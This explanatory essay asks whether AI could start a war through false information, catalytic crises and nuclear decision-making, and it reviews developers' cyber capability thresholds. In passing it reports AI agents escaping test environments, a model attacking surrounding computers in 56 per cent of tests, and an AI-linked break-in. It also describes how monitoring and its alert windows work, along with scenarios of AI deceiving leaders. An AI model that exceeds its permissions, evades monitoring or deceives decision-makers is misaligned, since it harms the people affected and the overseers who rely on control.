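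The hoax was discovered largely because Pakistani leaders also told foreign governments about the threat. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, contacted the real Mukherjee, who said he had made no such call. According to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, which revealed the hoax, the caller had also tried to reach Rice but did not get past her office's checks. Pakistan's information minister insisted that the call to Zardari had come from an official Indian number.

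*Dawn* later reported that the caller was a militant in a Pakistani prison. If that is true, a prisoner with a mobile phone put a nuclear-armed state's air force on alert. The hoax didn't need much skill to work for a day, because the caller threatened just what Pakistani leaders feared.

On 24 May 2017, hackers posted false statements attributed to Qatar's ruler on the website of the state news agency, in which he seemed to praise Iran, the main rival of neighbouring Saudi Arabia. Qatar announced within about an hour that the agency had been hacked, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting the remarks. Partly as a result, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations with Qatar on 5 June and closed their borders and airspace to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

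It is doubtful that the lie deceived the governments that acted on it. They had quarrelled with Qatar for years and had 12 days to consider its denial. In July 2017 *The Washington Post* reported that, according to US intelligence officials, senior Emirati officials had discussed the plan the day before the hack. The Emirates denied any involvement. The false quotations may have been more an excuse for the blockade than a cause of it.

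The crisis did not become a war either. That September, Kuwait's ruler, who was mediating, said that military action had been stopped, but the blockading states said they had never considered any.

The fake video of Ukraine's president failed almost completely. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website that appeared to show Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. It also spread on social media, but the face did not match the body and the voice sounded wrong. The Ukrainian government had warned of such a fake two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video dismissing it. There are no known reports of soldiers surrendering because of it.

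Whoever made the video wanted to end Ukraine's resistance, not start a war. The video is a poor guide to what a fake could do now, because AI makes much better videos than it did in 2022. But Zelensky's reply would have worked even against a perfect fake, as long as people could recognise the real message. A leader who is asleep, on a plane or cut off from communications could not reply so quickly.

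### What made the lies more dangerous

All six cases happened between countries that already distrusted each other or were already at war. This is probably not a coincidence, since a false threat from a friendly country would make most governments suspect a mistake. But because hostility was present every time, the cases can't show how much difference it made. They differ more in the other respects:

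| Case | Channel | Time available | What exposed the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Standard intelligence report | Until the planned interception | Officials looked into how the analyst had written the report |
| NORAD, 1979 | Main warning screens | Minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| Soviet satellite, 1983 | Main warning system | Minutes | An officer's judgement, then the lack of any missiles |
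| Pakistan, 2008 | Telephone call to the president | Unclear, during a crisis | The real minister's denial |
| Qatar, 2017 | State news agency | 12 days | Qatar's denial, which its opponents rejected |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Hacked website and social media | Little for soldiers in combat | The real president's video |

Whether the false information came through a trusted channel seems to have mattered a great deal. The forged instruction to Ukrainian soldiers appeared on a television website, and armies don't normally give orders that way. The false report about the ship looked like any other intelligence report. In Pakistan, a telephone call was apparently enough because the caller claimed to be an official who could plausibly have made the threat.

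Short deadlines made the missile warnings frightening, but they also meant that the truth soon became obvious, because any real missiles would arrive within minutes. A false claim about a ship's cargo, by contrast, can go undetected until somebody opens the containers.

Independent checks ended the danger in most of these cases, and nobody had to outwit the source of the falsehood. Rice only needed to speak to Mukherjee; she did not need to know how the hoaxer had got through to Zardari. Even a very persuasive AI might have trouble deceiving a listener who can separately phone the person it is impersonating.

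Qatar is the exception, and an important one, because a correction helps only if the people who receive it are willing to change their minds. An AI trying to push a government into a conflict might do best to choose one that already wanted an excuse. The petition experiments are consistent with this, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

### Cases that never reach the list

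None of these six false alarms led to a war, but this does not show that false alarms are harmless. Historians would classify one that did lead to a war as a cause of the war, not as a near miss.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a partial example. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented an account of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used the account in a speech to the United Nations six weeks before the invasion, even though the German intelligence officers who had questioned Curveball had doubts about him. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied. His story did not cause the war by itself, because the Bush administration had several other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein. But the case shows that a lie can go uncorrected until a war begins if it supports what leaders already believe.

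Records of near misses are also uneven. The NORAD alarm reached the American press within days, but Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Four people talked to CNN about the ship, but a more secretive military might have kept the incident from the public. China has published very little about its own false alarms, but that does not mean it has had fewer.

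Dramatic cases also get far more attention than routine ones. In a 1980 report, the US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. All ended harmlessly, but by a common statistical rule of thumb, that record is still compatible with a chance of disaster of up to about 2 per cent per alarm. The chance would presumably be higher during a crisis.

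Nobody can be sure what would have happened if the checks had failed. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, the result might have been an apology, a fight at sea or something much worse. So the claim that an incident "almost started a war" is a guess, even when it comes from somebody who was there.

### Ordinary mistakes or rogue systems

Sam Biddle, a journalist at *The Intercept*, sees the ship incident as a reason to worry more about how armed forces ordinarily use AI than about rogue superintelligence. CNN drew a similar lesson. As Ynet summarized it, the more immediate danger is that people will make momentous decisions based on false information from AI, rather than that AI will go out of control.

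There are good reasons for this view. The ordinary danger has already produced a close call, while an AI that deliberately deceives a government into war is still hypothetical. Military use of AI is also spreading quickly. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy that aims to give advanced models to three million military and civilian staff. But different parts of the government use different tools, and CNN's sources said there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that urgency about AI's dangers has not kept up with the military's growing use of it.

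Mistakes may also have killed people already. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting system used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a letter about AI to President Trump from two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, mentioned a strike on an Iranian primary school that killed 123 children. It is unclear how much AI was to blame. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In his view, targeting had been declining as a career for two decades, so the human checks may have been weak before AI arrived.

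The letter to Trump also raises the possibility that false information could reach a leader directly. Raskin and Garcia cite press reports that in December 2025 Trump spent hours talking to Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. If a president consults a chatbot himself, there may be no analyst or planner to notice a mistake.

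But Biddle's argument does not show that rogue systems are unimportant, because an AI's mistakes and its lies can lead to conflict in much the same way. In both cases, an AI produces a false claim, a person trusts it, the claim comes to look like official information, and somebody acts before checking it. The officers preparing to board the ship could not have told from the finished report whether the chatbot had made a mistake or lied. The Arms Control Association worries that AI could create "false confidence" in the information that influences nuclear decisions, a concern that applies to both errors and lies. It wants governments to examine ordinary sensors and intelligence systems as well as the nuclear ones.

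Some safeguards would therefore help with both. If armed forces required somebody to trace an alarming claim back to its original evidence before acting on it, they would catch many honest mistakes and make deliberate deception harder. Making the AI more accurate is the obvious way to reduce mistakes, and it would have prevented the confusion over the ship. But officers would also trust a more accurate AI more, which would make it easier for an AI that had been waiting to lie to deceive them.

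## Whether a crisis started by an AI would become a war

Even a successful lie only creates a crisis, and a government still has to decide to fight. On 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile, and India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not fire back. A false report of a missile would not necessarily start a war either, since a real one from a nuclear-armed enemy did not.

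In 1914, by contrast, a few young assassins killed the heir to the Austrian throne, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were fighting. The assassins wanted to end Austrian rule over Bosnia and had not planned a world war. But Austria-Hungary was looking for a reason to crush Serbia, and Germany promised to support it. Neither India nor Pakistan wanted a war in 2022. An AI that caused a crisis to start a war would depend on governments behaving as they did in 1914.

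### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two countries that a third party sets off. American strategists were already discussing the idea in the 1950s, when they expected many more countries to get nuclear weapons, and Herman Kahn described the problem in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). For example, a small nuclear power might secretly attack one superpower in the hope that the victim would blame the other superpower.

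Sometimes a third party may want only a crisis. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s. It planned to reveal them if it faced a serious military threat, hoping the United States would step in. It never had to carry out this plan. Nobody is known to have started a nuclear war between two other states.

The danger seemed to shrink once the superpowers had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack. A government that can still retaliate next week has less reason to retaliate before it knows who attacked. From 1963, a direct line between Washington and Moscow also made it easier for each government to ask the other what had happened. Both protections would work against an AI too, as long as leaders were willing to wait and believed the answers.

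In September 2026, Ankit Panda proposed that an AI could act as a third party in a crisis between two nuclear states. It might worsen an existing crisis instead of starting a new one, and war might not be its goal. Panda also points out that attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack, is difficult. Even a government that correctly identified an AI as the culprit might wrongly believe, under pressure and without firm proof, that its enemy controlled the AI.

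An enemy government's denial that it ordered an attack would not prove its innocence, because a guilty government would deny it too. A guilty government could also blame a rogue AI, and that excuse would become more believable the more often real rogue AIs caused trouble.

The break-ins of 2026 suggest that attribution can be slow. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI identified its own models, and OpenAI took almost three months to notify Australia about the Medicare break-in. Both times OpenAI had records of what its models had done and eventually came forward. If an AI paid for its own computing, as in Panda's proposal, there might be no developer with such records to come forward.

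A government can avoid a war without knowing who or what started the crisis, as long as it doesn't act on a guess. Panda argues only that the possibility of a catalytic war deserves study, and does not estimate how likely one is.

### Who can order nuclear use

A war between nuclear states could begin with conventional weapons, and many commanders can order their use. Far fewer people can order a nuclear attack:

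| State | Who can order nuclear use |
|---|---|
| United States | The president |
| Russia | The president, though outsiders disagree about whether a senior defence official must also agree |
| China | The chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi Jinping |
| France | The president |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister |
| India | A political council chaired by the prime minister |
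| Pakistan | A council of civilian and military leaders |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un |

Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it has not published any such rules. The entry for China is based on AI Frontiers, but China reveals little about how its leaders would make the decision in practice.

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anybody's agreement. The two-person rule applies to the people who handle and launch the weapons, and they check that an order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. They may refuse an illegal order, but they might have only minutes to decide whether an order is illegal.

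*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some kind of public statement that people, not machines, will decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, but it does not specify whether people or machines would carry out the strike.

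In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending this agreement to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make separate statements if they can't agree on a joint one. In its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress also called for keeping a human "in the loop".

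These commitments are useful, but they mostly concern who makes the final decision. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, asks in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) what "in the loop" means, since that may depend on how the president is informed. If an AI chose and summarised the reports a president saw, the president could make every decision personally and still be badly misled. The commitments also include no inspections, so each government has to trust the others to keep them.

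When one person has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, everybody knows whose order counts, and an AI could not get a valid order by fooling a general. But a deceiver has to convince only that one person, whom nobody has the formal power to overrule.

McDermott (2026) is particularly concerned about this in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*. Many leaders of newer nuclear powers run personal regimes, where institutions and public opinion do less to restrain them, so their own psychology matters more. She discusses four common biases:

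- **Overconfidence** is being surer of one's judgement than one's record justifies.
- **The planning fallacy** is expecting a plan to go faster and more smoothly than similar plans have gone.
- **The illusion of validity** is trusting a conclusion because the story fits together, even if the evidence is poor.
- **The prominence effect** is letting the goal that seems most important, such as national security, outweigh everything else one claims to value.

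The illusion of validity would probably help a deceiver most, since a forger can make a story more consistent than the truth usually is.

Requiring a second person to approve a nuclear attack could fix some of this, and would help most if that person had different advisers and sources. But it would also slow the response to a real attack and give an enemy a second person to kill or cut off. Nuclear states that fear a surprise attack have generally preferred speed.

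### When AI models play the leaders

Some researchers have put AI models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether the models start wars. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight countries over 14 days. In each run, one model controlled all eight, and each day every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear attacks. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios, and did not tell the models that it was a simulation.

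All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions. The countries that GPT-3.5 controlled together took nearly 600 actions per game, so in the scenario that began without conflict they launched an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per game.

A raw version of GPT-4, without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time. It once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results. All five models they tested are now obsolete.

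Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what to do, so they could bluff. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

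At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the games reached at least the threat of a strategic strike, meaning one against the enemy's homeland. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
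| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading about GPT-5.2. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. These replacements took GPT-5.2 to all-out war both times, although it had already chosen very aggressive actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

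These accidents are relevant to catalytic war because only the player who had one knew it was an accident. The other player saw an escalation and had to guess whether it was deliberate. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Testing a model only in scenarios without deadlines could still make it look much safer than it is.

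Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, got results that look far more reassuring. They asked eight models what a country should do in 151 nuclear-policy situations, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the questions about escalation, less than 2 per cent of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, and 8 to 22 per cent recommended threatening to use them.

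Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't be the only explanation for the gap. Another reason is that Payne measured how many games included a nuclear attack, while Jensen and colleagues measured how many answers chose one. In Payne's experiment, the two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, about 45 per cent of such games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design. Payne's models had an opponent, a history of threats and a game to win, while the models in the other study answered a single question with five options.

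The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers but not others. Models chose a nuclear option more often for North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than for the United States (10 per cent). This may partly reflect real differences in policy. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison in which seven models were most aggressive when they played the United States. That comparison also covered intervention and other uses of force, so a country's score may depend heavily on what the researchers ask.

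### People and models compared

Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark included human players. The *New York Post* nevertheless ran a headline on Payne's results calling AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers describes the headline as accurate, but Payne's experiment could not show that it is. Payne compares the models' behavior with history. No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but real leaders have had much more to lose than a player in a game.

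*Human vs. Machine* (2024) directly compared national security experts with players simulated by language models, in a war game between the United States and China with two rounds of decisions. The experts and the simulated players agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the others, but how aggressive the models were depended on the set-up, such as whether a model wrote out a discussion between team members or just stated what the team would do. The models also failed to reproduce how the players' backgrounds and preferences affected their choices, so a model is a poor stand-in for a particular leader.

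All these experiments measure what models choose when somebody puts them in charge. Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let them make nuclear decisions. In the war scenario, a human leader decides, and the AI has to influence that person. How readily a model fires missiles in a game may not indicate how well it could persuade or deceive a president into firing them.

A more relevant experiment would give an AI adviser to some of the human leaders in a war game and compare their decisions with those of the leaders without one. Jensen and colleagues recommend research on how people and models make such decisions together. The existing games are more useful for judging the danger of honest but bad advice. An adviser that often suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal, even if it almost never suggests an attack.

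### A higher risk without a rogue AI

Lin and the psychologist Paul Slovic think that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without any intention of its own. In their October 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they argue that current AI systems can worsen existing weaknesses in human judgement.

Slovic has spent decades studying one such weakness, psychic numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In his 2007 experiment with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people gave about twice as much to help one named hungry child as they gave after reading statistics about millions. A leader who feels the difference between one death and two may feel almost none between 10 million and 20 million. An AI that reduced both tolls to figures in a table of options would do nothing to correct this.

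Slovic and Lin also worry that AI can produce reports and recommendations faster than leaders can read them, and that a rival using similar tools may respond faster too. Each side then has less time to notice that the other has misunderstood something. This can happen even if everyone involved, including the AI, is trying to help.

This argument needs fewer assumptions than the one about a superintelligence, because it does not require an AI to have secret goals, break into anything or deliberately fool anyone. But it is hard to say how much extra risk it implies. AI could also reduce some of these weaknesses, for instance by pointing out that a report has only one source or reminding a leader of an overlooked option.

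Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, argues that nuclear wars may be inevitable unless countries eliminate the weapons, because people are deceived by both AI and their own minds. Even a small annual risk adds up. If it stayed at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be about 63 per cent. But nobody knows the annual risk, and it can fall as well as rise, so "inevitable" is too strong even if Slovic is right about the psychology.

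### Why governments would keep the decision

Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that governments will not hand over nuclear decisions to machines. Some of his reasons are technical. For example, there has never been a nuclear war between nuclear-armed opponents for an AI to learn from, and an enemy might manipulate the data it receives. His main reason is political. People who have fought their way to the top of a government think highly of their own judgement, and dictators are even less likely to share power with a machine.

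Armed forces also have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it to find and track moving targets in long campaigns, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to its suppliers, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is good evidence of what China's military was openly trying to buy, but it would not reveal a secret project.

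Singer is less convincing when he argues that leaders won't let AI advice override their own judgement. A reader who commented on the article expects leaders to use AI advisers, at least as one source among several, if the advice is fast and usually right. President Trump's reported conversations with Grok about Venezuela suggest this has already begun. Leaders can also follow bad advice without feeling that it is overriding their judgement, if it supports what they already wanted to do.

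The same reader mentions Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s also known as "Dead Hand", as a precedent for automating retaliation. By most accounts, it was designed to let a few officers in a bunker launch missiles if nuclear explosions had cut off the country's leaders. It was only partly automatic, since the officers still had to act, but it shows that a government may automate much of the process if its leaders fear being killed before they can respond.

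More importantly, a leader who refuses to delegate the decision can still be deceived. Singer himself writes that fakes made with AI have misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. His title, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, is compatible with a human starting a war because they believed an AI's lie.

Singer thinks AI is already making war more likely in three ways. The first is an arms race. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to America's 3,700, but leaders may still believe that being far behind in AI would leave them defenceless, so they spend more and trust each other less. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, described a related danger in the World Economic Forum's *Resilience, Peace and Security* (2018). If AI could find all of a country's hidden missiles, that country might fear losing them in a surprise attack, even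 if its rival planned none. Such fears would weaken the protection that submarines have provided since the Cold War.

The second is miscalculation. Spies can count ships and warheads, but they can't easily tell how well a rival's military AI would work in battle, so leaders may overestimate their own side or panic about the other. They may also act on an AI's mistakes, as American forces nearly did with the Chinese ship.

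The third is speed. Singer's main example is the boost-glide missile, which uses AI-enabled controls to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. The defender may notice it much later than an ordinary long-range missile, even though it does not fly much faster. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and respond, and Singer thinks such weapons could cut this to less than ten. The checks that exposed earlier false alarms would then have to work faster, or leaders would have to accept that they might be unable to respond until after an attack.

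These three dangers would also make it easier for a hostile AI to turn a crisis into a war. Singer treats them as a reason to pay less attention to dramatic scenarios and more to arms control. His advice is sound whether or not a hostile AI is involved, because leaders with more time to decide are harder to rush into a mistake.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

Accounts of AI catastrophe often go on to claim that the war would kill everybody. RAND, an American research institute that helped to develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War, examined this in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

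His three-person team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

For the nuclear scenario, the team assumed that an AI could somehow launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, and concluded that some people would probably survive. Humans are too widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Soot from the fires would cool the planet, but less than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did. The team could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, though they thought causing it would be immensely difficult.

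They also identified four requirements for an AI to cause extinction by any route. It would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that pose the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating after the people who maintain it were gone, because it would still have to find survivors.

Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that describes nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, though unlikely ones. The disagreement with RAND's team may be smaller than it sounds, because the team thought a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, which doesn't rule out extinction.

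Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that nobody should expect to predict a superintelligence's method also applies to the study, which covered only three familiar threats. This is a reasonable objection to treating the study as proof that humanity is safe from AI. It is much weaker against the conclusion about nuclear war, which depends on the number of warheads and the size of the planet. An AI's intelligence would not change either, though the AI might find ways to make the aftermath worse.

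Extinction is the wrong threshold for judging the danger of a war started by an AI, because a war could be among the worst events in history and still leave billions of people alive. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people through famine, and one between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. Those figures depend on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and a 2018 study at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that a regional war might put far less there than earlier studies had assumed. But even without famine, nuclear attacks on a few large cities could kill millions of people.

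An AI would also need fewer capabilities to cause such a war than to cause extinction. It would not have to control the missiles if it could mislead the people who do, and it would not have to hunt down survivors.

An AI that started a crisis would probably still need electricity, working computers and people to repair them. A nuclear war could destroy all of these, so even a selfish AI would have a strong reason to avoid one. But that reason only helps if the AI foresees the war, and an AI that wanted a small crisis could misjudge how far frightened governments would escalate it.

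## How cyber-offence and manipulation risks are rated

AI companies have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to train further or release, even though nobody can calculate the chance that an AI will start a war. They mostly do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a developer sets in advance and above which it is supposed to add stronger safeguards.

A model's abilities are only one part of a risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the hazard, which is usually something the model can do, from the event that turns it into harm and from the consequences. Petrol in a garage is a hazard, for example, and a dropped match is the event. A capability threshold measures the hazard, but not how likely the event is or how much harm would follow.

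### From a score to a rating

For some abilities, a company can set a warning score. OpenAI tests whether models can find the mistakes in biology experiments, and sets the warning score at 36.4 per cent because that is about what a strong human expert gets. GPT-6 Astra scored 48 per cent.

OpenAI's system card for Astra gives no such cutoff for hacking. The thresholds are written descriptions, and experts have to judge whether the evidence fits them. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels for hacking. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice.

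A model reaches Critical, the higher level, if it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so two careful people could rate the same results differently.

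OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, because a model that can break into hardened systems might do so before release. At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which most wars between major powers would cause.

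### How the companies' thresholds differ

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to give itself time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. A model that reaches the critical level needs better protection against theft, and Google has to make a case that its safeguards are adequate before a general release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assesses hacking against a critical capability level.

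OpenAI's Critical level depends on what a model can do by itself, while Google's depends on how much harm the model would add. A model could reach one level without the other. For example, a model that halved the work of thousands of ordinary criminals might add a great deal of harm without being able to break into any hardened system. OpenAI's level is closer to the war claim, which is about an AI that attacks well-defended targets without human help.

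Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no cyber threshold, so no level of hacking skill automatically commits the company to anything under the policy. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that could automate research, and one concerns misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. Anthropic still takes precautions against hacking. It restricted access to Mythos Preview and gives its public models cyber safeguards.

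Two of Anthropic's thresholds are still relevant to war. The automated research threshold includes weapons development among the fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power, although Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research. The misaligned AI threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are capable of some subterfuge. Anthropic thinks this mainly describes AI used inside AI companies for now, but expects it may later apply to AI used in government. An AI that advised a defence ministry would be one example.

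| Developer | Cyber threshold | What reaching it requires | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: removes limits on the scale of attacks. Critical: attacks hardened systems by itself | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Not tracked since 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Adds harm on a severe scale by helping with high-impact attacks | A case for the safeguards before general release, and better protection against theft | Has its own threshold |
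| Anthropic | None | Nothing automatic | No separate threshold |

The companies also differ in how firmly they commit themselves. Anthropic used to promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its policy now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research.

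That could well be true, but any developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic tries to deal with this by promising to meet some of its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too. That depends on someone being able to check what the competitors are doing.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

The first public step was OpenAI's 7 August statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. All its earlier models had been at High or below. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent.

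Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the statement. The company was therefore promising to contain a more capable model just after failing to contain weaker ones.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results) on its latest models. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. The Astra rating was one reason for the slowdown, but OpenAI later dated the start of the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. That accident may therefore have slowed the company at least as much as the threshold did.

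OpenAI used the time partly to expand its monitoring, which examines a model's actions and written reasoning. The company estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it monitors. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to stop the model. An hour should be short enough to interrupt a long attack, since even GPT-6.2 Astra took over five hours in its fastest run through the Zero Energy network. But it could be too long to prevent a single harmful action, such as deleting a database.

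On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and on 3 September it released the model. Only 27 days had passed since the first statement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic maintained that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause.

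The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model if the model had good enough safeguards. OpenAI concentrated on the dangers that someone might use Astra for an attack and that Astra might attack something without permission. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests and gave only selected testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. In a test with requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model, OpenAI also uses separate software to block dangerous answers.

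For the second danger, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding computers instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This is a big improvement, but OpenAI had designed the test around a known incident and had trained Astra to respect such limits. A week after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that having no failures in such tests does not show that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

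### What the Critical rating covers

OpenAI explained the rating in plainer language than the threshold uses. "With the right tools and access", it wrote, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This is slightly weaker than the formal wording, because a person could still intervene without guiding each step. It also describes only the first way to reach Critical. The second requires a complete attack, which would be closer to what the war scenario needs.

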